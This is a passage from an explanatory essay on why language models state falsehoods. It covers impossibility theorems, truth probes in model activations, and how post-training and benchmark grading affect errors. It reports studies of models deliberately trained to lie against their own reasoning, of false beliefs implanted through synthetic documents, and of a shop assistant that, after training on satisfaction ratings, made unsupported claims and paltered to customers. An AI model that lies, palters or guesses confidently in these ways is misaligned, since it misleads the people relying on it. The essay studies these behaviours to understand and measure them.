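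Models nevertheless make errors where the bound is zero. They became notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although publications usually appear in several places, such as an author's web page and other people's bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores titles less well than a database would. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten attempts it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Such errors come from the network's design or from how it uses what it has learned, and a better model can avoid them even if its corpus contains the same facts.

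A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never states a falsehood. For the same reason, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's web page explaining the preprint, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and three of the preprint's four researchers worked there, but the conclusion follows from the formula. A model that declines to answer where its corpus would state a date has a large δ, which can reduce the bound to zero.

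Despite the title of their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala warn that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce errors while making the model less well calibrated. They point to charts of how OpenAI's GPT-4 did on a multiple-choice exam. Its probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards. They add that the charts measure a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem, so they illustrate the point without testing it. Post-training can also increase errors if the people grading a model reward guesses.

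### An experiment with film facts and biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year from IMDb. They trained a model on 10,000 of these lists, including repeats, and had it generate 10,000 more. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated lists that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

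The direction of the effect agrees with the theorem, but at first its size seems not to, since a calibrated model trained only on facts seen once should be wrong nearly every time. Poor calibration must account for the missing half of the errors, and Miao and Kearns found that calibration got worse as the singleton rate rose. They gave up estimating exact coefficients because these varied between models, so the experiment supports the general relationship more than the formula. Some of a bigram model's errors may also come from its short context, since models with longer contexts memorised more and hallucinated less.

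Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating a small part of the training data, which made the models overconfident about those facts and more likely to write them. With bigram models, repeating about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The researchers also trained small neural networks on invented biographies. When 28% of the facts appeared once in the training data, repeating 5% of the examples ten times at the end of training cut T5-Small's hallucinations by about 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. Two versions of GPT-2 improved by only 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start of training, and got worse when it came at the end.

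This is good evidence that a model can produce fewer falsehoods by giving up some calibration, at least with artificial data and small networks. It is less clear that this helps people who want answers, since a model can lower its error rate by repeating a few facts. The journal lists reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, who are well qualified to check the mathematics but have a stake in the outcome.

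### A clerk who has to name a date

A person who has never come across a stranger's birthday is in the same position as the model. Suppose a clerk has learned birthdays from the same documents and remembers them perfectly, but 20% of the questions she answers are about people the documents don't mention. If she has to name a date every time, she will on average get 364 in 365 of those questions wrong, or 19.9% of all her answers. The parity objection is right about this case, because anyone forced to guess would make the same errors, however they were trained and whether or not they care about the truth.

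If the clerk may say "I don't know" and can tell which birthdays she has learned, her error rate falls to zero. A calibrated model with the same option still outputs a date about as often as the answers in its corpus give one. If half the answers to such questions in its corpus were "I don't know", the model would output "I don't know" half the time and an invented date the other half. Adding more such replies to the corpus therefore helps less than one might expect, because they reflect gaps in their writers' knowledge, which are a poor guide to the facts the model has not learned.

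The theorem applies to a witness who is free to abstain only if she speaks about things she has not learned as often, and as specifically, as informed people do. Students come close to this in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues make this comparison themselves and add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, though they offer no data on how well people learn it. The comparison helps distinguish ignorance from the pressure to guess, which critics of language models tend to confuse. People, like models, are ignorant of one-off facts because they have a limited sample. The pressure to guess comes from matching the training text, and a defender of the parity objection would need separate evidence that people are under a similar pressure.

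### Truths chosen to defeat the model

Other impossibility theorems do not depend on calibration or the amount of data. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses Cantor's diagonal argument. It starts with a numbered list of models, including every stage of each model's training, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the right answer to each question also differs from the answers of all earlier models on the list, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

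The proof is sound, but the right answers in it depend on what the models say, unlike ordinary facts such as the capital of Australia. The theorem shows that no single way of training a model succeeds in every possible world, but it leaves open how well a model can do in this one. Xu and colleagues also grant that a model that never answers doesn't hallucinate, and that their theorem does not apply when a model gets outside knowledge from a source such as a search engine or a database.

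Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a false answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first twenty questions and wrong about the rest gives a false answer about once in a million answers. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of error as small as one likes, provided the trainer knows something about how long the questions tend to be.

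Their result means that the diagonal argument has no practical force given enough training data, but the amount needed may be very large. They assume nothing about the structure of language or of the facts, so the answer to one question need not help with any other. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows. If birthdays and minutes of town meetings follow this pattern, a growing corpus will keep adding facts that appear only once, and there will always be others it lacks.

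The diagonal argument may apply to people as well as language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes that hallucination is inevitable for any learning system in an open-ended domain, which would include human beings. The proof requires a learner whose answers some program could reproduce. If a person meets that condition, there is a possible set of truths for which she would answer infinitely many questions wrongly, if she lived long enough to hear them all. Even then, the result would be of little use to either side of the debate, because it gives no error rate for people or models.

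In some versions the learner isn't allowed to stay silent. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it cannot generate, and counts a refusal as a failure. A woman who has to say a sentence she cannot say fails in the same way. But if she refuses, she has said nothing false, so this result is about completing tasks and has little to do with testimony.

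Xu and colleagues also discuss limits that don't depend on an invented truth. One standard problem is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for such problems. If they are right, a model with a modest limit on its computing time must get some large cases wrong or decline to answer. A person working by hand faces the same limit and reaches it much sooner.

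### Saying only valid things, or saying all of them

The remaining results come from Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025). Kalai and colleagues summarise them as showing that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A "language" here is any collection of valid strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements on some subject.

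The problem appears in a guessing game where a player hears 4, 8 and 12 and must name other members of the collection they come from. The collection could be the multiples of four or all the even numbers. If she names only multiples of four, she will be right either way, but she will never name 6 even if it belongs. If she tries 6, she may be wrong. More examples can settle this case, but the theorems concern collections with so many possible rules that some doubt of this kind always remains.

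The theorems assume a learner who hears only valid examples and is never told that 6 would be wrong. That describes pretraining on a clean corpus fairly well, but not a player who can ask about 6 before answering. Human learners can often ask, and so can a model with a search engine. Validity and breadth also conflict in the theorems only for a learner who has to cover everything. A court asks a witness about what she saw, and nobody faults her for leaving out other truths. People expect a chatbot to answer questions on almost any subject, which puts it closer to the position of the learner who has to cover everything.

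## Whether a model separates true from false internally

The clerk who could say "I don't know" made no errors because she could tell which birthdays she had learned. A language model can do the same only if something inside it differs between right answers and invented ones. Some critics deny that this difference exists. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that the mechanisms a bare model uses to predict words "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of those words. Levinstein and Herrmann quote and dispute this claim in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The random-walk picture suggests much the same as Shanahan's claim. Researchers can check whether the difference exists because they can read every number that an open model computes.

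### Why prediction might need the difference

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Somebody who writes a list of products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors, only has to multiply. A model reading the list from left to right sees each product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what follows. Similarly, scientists write up results they have already seen, but a model has to predict those results from the description of the method.

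The same argument applies to truth. If a teacher has marked each sum in a scanned exercise book "right" or "wrong", a model can't predict the marks well without some way of checking the sums.

But this shows only what a perfect predictor would need. Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect current models to factor large numbers, and penalizing a model's wrong predictions doesn't guarantee that it will learn to make right ones. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann argue more modestly that a network trained only to predict words might do better if it distinguished true statements from false ones, just as an investor who cares only about profit does better with accurate beliefs about companies. They add that accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some situations, so whether a model draws this distinction is largely an empirical question.

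Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose a specific advantage, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A page that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. Suppose each document makes two claims, which are both right with probability ρ and otherwise both picked at random from a huge number of possible answers. A model that ignores the first claim has to give the right second answer a probability of about ρ every time. One that has checked the first claim can give it nearly 1 in accurate documents and nearly 0 in the others. The average saving per document is

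−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

This comes to one bit if half the documents are accurate, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Their evidence that real text has this pattern is thin. In a collection of 2,913 articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels normally record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false. The work by Joshi and colleagues on groups of writers supports the idea better.

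Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer network on artificial documents, 99% of them accurate. Within 1,000 batches, it had memorised the right answers and predicted them even in documents that began with a wrong one. After about 7,500 batches, its internal numbers abruptly began to separate true from false. At roughly the same time, it began giving the right answer a lower probability in documents that started with a wrong one. The separation arose because the network's representations of a subject and its usual answer nearly cancelled when combined, while those of a subject and a wrong answer did not. In effect, the network compared the answer in the text with the one it had stored. This network developed no such separation when every training document was accurate.

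Small networks trained on English sentences went through the same two phases. The researchers present this as one possible route and don't claim that large models use it. The "true" answer in these experiments is just the usual one, so if a corpus usually gave the wrong answer, the same mechanism would treat the right answer as the mismatch.

### How a probe works

When a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each list. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether the sentence was true.

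To build one, researchers feed the model several hundred statements that they have labelled true or false, and record the activations at the end of each. They use the end because information in these networks flows only forwards, so the activations at an earlier word can't reflect the words after it. They then fit the classifier. One easy method averages the activations for the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and takes the difference:

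θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

θ is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. A new statement's score is how far its activations lie along θ, measured from the overall average.

A probe trained on statements about cities may score well on similar statements because it has learned something about place names rather than truth, so researchers also test it on other topics. They may also add θ to the model's activations while it processes a false statement, to see whether its answer changes.

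Levinstein and Herrmann use the example of a man whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market to explain why accuracy isn't enough. The nephew can forecast share prices very well by reversing his uncle's tips. His forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. A probe could likewise extract accurate information that the model never uses.

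### Cities, numbers and Spanish words

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied Meta's LLaMA-2 models, now several generations old. The experiments used simple statements about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger, and what a Spanish word means. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. Probes did worse on the smallest model, whose activations grouped some statements by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

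Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting likely text. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability the model assigned was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated statements about Spanish words. A probe they trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on statements like these. This is good evidence that the activations contain more than a measure of how plausible a sentence sounds.

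For the intervention, they showed the model a Spanish word with a translation and had it complete "This statement is:" with "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then shifted the activations along a probe's direction. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it normally had for true ones, or the reverse. The table gives the effects for directions found by the method of averages.

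| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Comparisons of numbers, both ways round | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row shows that a direction learned from sentences about cities can reverse whether a model labels statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. The last row complicates this result, because the direction for likely text also had a large effect, although it classified statements poorly. The strong correlation between truth and probability (0.95) for plain statements about Spanish words may explain that effect. Marks and Tegmark list it among the questions they could not answer.

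Probes could also be accurate but have little influence. Those fitted by logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as well as those fitted by the method of averages. But in the 13B model, the direction that logistic regression found from the plain statements about cities had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the method of averages.

### Sentences with "not"

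Levinstein and Herrmann found reason to distrust probes when they tested them on negated statements. Following Azaria and Mitchell's method, they trained probes on several topics and tested them on another, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly. On negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated science statements only to between 53% and 60%.

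They had no more success with a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a probe that gives the two statements probabilities that add up to 1 and lie far apart, as they should if exactly one of the two is true. The probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate at telling true statements from false ones. In the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for the plain sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones, because they had learned to detect the word "not".

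Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found part of the explanation by training a probe at every layer of four newer models. They scored the probes by AUROC, which is 1 if every true statement ranks above every false one, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if the order is reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4. But from layer 4 to layer 10 its score on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked almost all the true ones below the false ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way began to handle both plain and negated statements. The early layers seem to register that Paris and France belong together, and only later layers combine this with the "not".

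This can't be the whole explanation, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed three of the last nine layers of a 60-layer model and their probes still failed. They also used an older model, more varied statements and a more complicated type of probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that whether a model has one is closely related to its capability. So a result for one model may not hold for others.

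Poulis and colleagues also found that, in the newer models, probes worked less well when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the directions the probes found, and could improve how well the probes transferred to other factual statements. If the direction depends on the prompt, it is hard to see it as a fixed label that the network attaches to each claim.

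### Truth or what people commonly say

Even a probe that handles negation may be detecting something other than truth. Researchers train probes on statements they can label with confidence, and Levinstein and Herrmann note that nearly all such statements are also widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would score just as well as a probe for "true". The method without labels has the same problem. If a claim has a 0.7 probability of being both true and commonly believed, it has a 0.3 probability of not being both, and these also add up to 1. Marks and Tegmark concede that their experiments can't separate truth from common belief.

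*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that labels reflect what the researchers know, which may differ from what the model has stored. A probe with only two classes also has no category for statements that are neither true nor false, and may assign them to one of the two with high confidence.

To separate truth from common belief, an experiment needs claims for which the two differ. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) created such claims artificially. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbooks, that presupposed a falsehood, such as that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, then applied a probe they had trained on general knowledge.

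For most of the falsehoods, the probe classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were mainly the most blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The retrained models also generally relied on the falsehoods in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and stuck to them when told that someone had trained them on something false.

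So the signal follows the training text even when the text is wrong. This is a small version of the corpus in which every atlas has swapped Paris and Tokyo, and the probe fails as expected. A person who had learned to bake only from such books would also sincerely say 450°F, so it would be odd to demand more of a model. The result rules out a truth detector that works independently of the text, but the signal could still reflect something like the model's own view rather than a tally of what documents say.

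Every falsehood was implanted with the same number of documents, yet the blatant ones took hold less well. Perhaps the network somehow compares a new claim with what it has already stored. But the original corpus must also have stated the inverse square law far more often than it mentioned the golfer Dustin Johnson's move to the LIV tour, the subject of another implanted falsehood. The difference could therefore come from how often the training text repeated the truth, rather than from how well each falsehood fit with everything else the network had stored.

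Slocum and colleagues also put the false claims in the prompt without retraining the model. The probe again mostly classified them as true, although the model tended to abandon them when challenged. This suggests that the probe at least partly detects what the current text presupposes, rather than a settled view that the model would maintain.

A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell them apart, always testing on a claim left out of the training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. Their success doesn't show that the model rejected the falsehoods, because the artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and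 the probes may have relied on that.

Arithmetic also helps separate truth from repetition, because most of the sums that Poulis and colleagues used, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, probably appear in no document. Right and wrong sums did separate, but in later layers than for simple facts. This separation looks more like the result of a calculation than a record of what people commonly say. The probes for simple facts also did not reliably work on tasks that needed several steps. "The truth direction" may therefore be several signals, one of which depends heavily on what the corpus repeats.

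### Predicting whether an answer will be right

A model could also avoid false answers without a general representation of truth, by detecting when it is likely to be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on Anthropic's models. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and measured the probability it gave to the answer being true. Larger models gave higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones, and their probabilities were fairly well calibrated. The models judged an answer better when they first saw several of their own attempts at the question.

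Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The models predicted well on the kinds of question used in training, and this ability partly carried over to other kinds, although calibration got worse. The predicted chance of success rose when the researchers added a relevant document to the prompt, as it should if the model is estimating whether it has the information it needs. The clerk needed this ability, but it is least dependable on unfamiliar kinds of question, where users would most want a warning.

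Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, answers a question or declines. They approximated the network with one made of simpler units, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and followed how the units raise or lower one another's activity. They found a group of units that promotes declining to answer and is active by default when a user asks a question. Other units respond to familiar names and suppress this group, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan. For the invented name Michael Batkin, the group stays active and the model replies that it doesn't know who he is.

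The researchers then switched on the units for familiar names while the model processed a question about Michael Batkin. The model answered that he was a chess player. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that these units affect whether the model answers.

The mechanism can also fail without any interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. It apparently recognised his name, which suppressed the default, but it had no reliable record of his papers. Such errors are particularly misleading because they concern people whose names the model seems to recognise. The researchers caution that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so other mechanisms may well be involved.

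### When the answer departs from the signal

A successful probe shows that the activations contain a usable signal. An engineer could use it to flag doubtful answers, for example. But the model's own answer may still contradict that signal.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a simple classifier using activations from the middle and last layers of Llama 3 8B was over 95% accurate at separating true from false statements about which languages people speak. They then had the model complete a similar sentence after two true or two false ones. The probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after the false ones. Their account predicts this, because a model that registers the earlier sentences as false can use that to predict more falsehoods. If so, the signal makes the model less truthful here. When the researchers shifted the activations towards "true", the probability of the right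 answer tended to rise, even after false sentences.

A model's internal signal of truth can also differ from its answer when training has led it to answer falsely. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82, including for lies that researchers had trained it to tell. The average rose to 0.88 when a version trained to be honest did the classifying. These tests covered lies, so they don't show how well a model would detect its own honest mistakes.

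Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, set a harder test with 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they took to be true. On models only prompted to lie, all four detectors he tried worked better as the models became more capable, across 31 models of up to a trillion parameters. On the 13 trained models, both activation probes and a detector based on word probabilities did much worse. The fourth detector, a judge that read the written reasoning, remained accurate, averaging 82% over lies and honest answers. That figure overstates the judge's performance, because Cooney had also used the written reasoning to establish what the models took to be true.

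## What later training changes, and how often current models are wrong

The lying models that Cooney tested learned to contradict their own reasoning only after pretraining. Developers also give commercial chatbots further training, normally to make their answers more useful and accurate. "Trained only to predict text" therefore describes the pretrained network but not the assistant that people talk to. Likewise, the lower bound on invented birthdays applies to a calibrated network that has only learned to match its corpus. Whether further training makes a model's answers more likely to be true depends on what the training rewards.

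### What the later stages reward

In one common form of post-training, the model writes an answer, a person or a program gives it a score r, and the software adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Training of this kind raises the expected reward,

Σ P(answer | question) × r(answer)

where the sum runs over all the answers the model might give. This formula doesn't mention truth either, so truth can affect training only through r.

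With a sum or a piece of code, a program can set the reward r to 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other. The expected reward is then the probability that the model answers correctly. For such questions, premise 2 of the argument from statistics is false, because the objective is the model's reliability. In the corpus where 70% of writers were right, pretraining penalized the model for giving the right answer a probability above 0.7, whereas the new reward keeps rising until that probability reaches 1. But this reward is available only where a program can tell whether an answer is right, and a program that checks only the total of a sum will give full reward to a model that reached it through two errors that cancel out.

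When people rate the answers, r reflects what they liked. Raters are slow, so developers usually train a second network to imitate them and use its scores instead. Training then rewards truth only as far as the raters notice it. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will mark down "Sydney", but one judging answers about an obscure statute may prefer the more confident answer.

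Developers can also reward a model for abstaining. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the guidelines don't assign a score to each outcome. Those scores would determine how sure a model should be before it answers.

With a search engine, a model can base its answer on a page written this morning, even if its parameters stay the same. But if developers reward answers that agree with the search results, they will fully reward a faithful summary of a false page. The model also has to know what to look for. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that a model has to understand the acronyms in a question to search for them efficiently.

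### More often right, but worse calibrated

A reward for right answers can damage calibration even as it improves reliability. Suppose that, on the model's information, one answer is 70% likely to be right and the only alternative 30%. If the model gives the first answer with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

which is highest when p = 1. A model that drew answers in the proportions 70 to 30 would be right 58% of the time. After training on the reward, it always gives the first answer and is right 70% of the time. But it now assigns that answer a probability of 1, so anyone who reads the probability as a measure of confidence will trust it too much.

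This may partly explain the drop in GPT-4's calibration that Kalai and Vempala pointed out. A loss of calibration is therefore not in itself evidence that a model has become less truthful, but it does remove one of the warnings that users or engineers might have relied on.

### Training a shop assistant to please customers

Rewards can also make a model's statements less true. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on ratings of user satisfaction. The models played an online shop assistant with access to a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices. The researchers varied the table's entry for the cheapest product, so that the feature the customer wanted was listed as present, listed as absent, or not listed. Another language model then classified the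 assistant's claims.

For Llama-3-8b, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in the following percentages of cases:

| What the table said | Before training on ratings | After training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not listed | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

The three situations were equally common. Before the training, the table therefore supported 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature. Afterwards it supported 39%, only slightly more than the 33% an assistant would get by saying yes to everybody. Meanwhile, the share of answers given the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which the researchers report as a 48% increase.

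Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They put the question about the feature to the model in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index, a measure of indifference to truth, is

1 − |r|

where r here is the correlation between those beliefs and what the assistant claimed. An assistant whose claims have nothing to do with its beliefs scores 1. A consistently honest one scores 0, and so does a consistent liar, because a liar's claims also depend on what he believes. After the training on ratings, the index rose by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. That conclusion depends on treating a multiple-choice probability as a belief, which is open to dispute.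 The drop from 73% to 39% doesn't depend on it.

The assistant also did more harm with literally true statements, which a test that counts only false statements would miss. The researchers call misleading people this way paltering, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the risks. They estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the value of what customers chose. The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled after the training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, and exceeded the loss from unsupported claims.

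In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the same kind of training increased four forms of misleading talk by only 8% to 10% each, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop. These figures are less reliable than the ones about product features, because a language model counted the cases and human judges agreed only slightly more often than chance about what belonged in each category.

The models are small and several generations old, and the reward was close to a worst case because it measured customers' satisfaction with claims they couldn't check, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial assistants mislead people. It does show that replacing text prediction with a human objective doesn't guarantee that a model will tell the truth, even when it has the right information.

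### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

Even a perfect checker can encourage false answers if it gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − (1 − q)L

Answering scores better on average than abstaining when q, the chance of being right, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has L = 0, so answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Under this grading, the clerk who has never seen a stranger's birthday should name a date, because she has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and loses nothing if she is wrong.

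An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence of t can set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. A test can also set a threshold t by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know", and nothing for a wrong answer. A model with probability q of being right then earns q on average by answering and t by abstaining, so answering scores better only when q is above t.

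Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. On WildBench's ten-point scale, a reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, while a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. Developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores, so the researchers argue that this favors models that guess, even when nobody intends it.

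The choice of score affects which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini first, although it was wrong nearly four times as often. Kalai and colleagues published figures on OpenAI's website in 2025 that differ by a few points but follow the same pattern.

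The researchers then told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its share of right answers rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its share of wrong answers rose much more, to 76.7%. About one in eleven of the additional answers was right, compared with 43% of those it had given without the instruction, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

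### Four models and 4,326 questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether grading would discourage developers from adopting a simple method of reducing errors. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models. In this method, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The user gets the first answer if they agree and "I don't know" if they don't. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores the researchers report with and without a penalty for errors.

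| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check | No answer, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a penalty of 1 point per error, all four models scored higher with the check.

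The researchers repeated the test with an "open rubric", meaning the question states how the examiner will score errors and abstentions. When the rubric set the threshold at 50%, all four models scored higher even without the check. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. Evidently the models could already hold back some of their worst guesses but hadn't done so unprompted. Adding the check raised the scores further.

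Adding the check also raised scores by 1 or 2 points out of 100 when the rubric set no penalty. But in that case the researchers had changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The result supports stating the rules, but it doesn't show that one fixed method wins under all of them.

At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. A model that answers only when it is at least 75% likely to be right gives at least three right answers for every wrong one on average, so its expected score can't be negative. The models therefore either overestimated their chances of being right or didn't follow the instruction.

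Kalai and colleagues didn't train any models in this experiment. The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show how much of the error in commercial models comes from that penalty. The researchers also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

### How to read a hallucination rate

Much of the recent data on errors comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the AA-Omniscience benchmark. Jackson and colleagues describe the original set of 6,000 questions, which an automated system wrote from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search engine. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong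 or not attempted. Three figures come out of this:

accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Readers often confuse accuracy with hallucination rate, but the two have different denominators. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, while the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered 86% of the remaining 43% wrongly, or about 37% of all the questions, and gave a partial answer or none on the other 6%. The net score that Artificial Analysis published, 20, confirms this, since 57 − 37 = 20. But Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 false answers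 for every right one. The correct ratio is 37 divided by 57, or 0.65.

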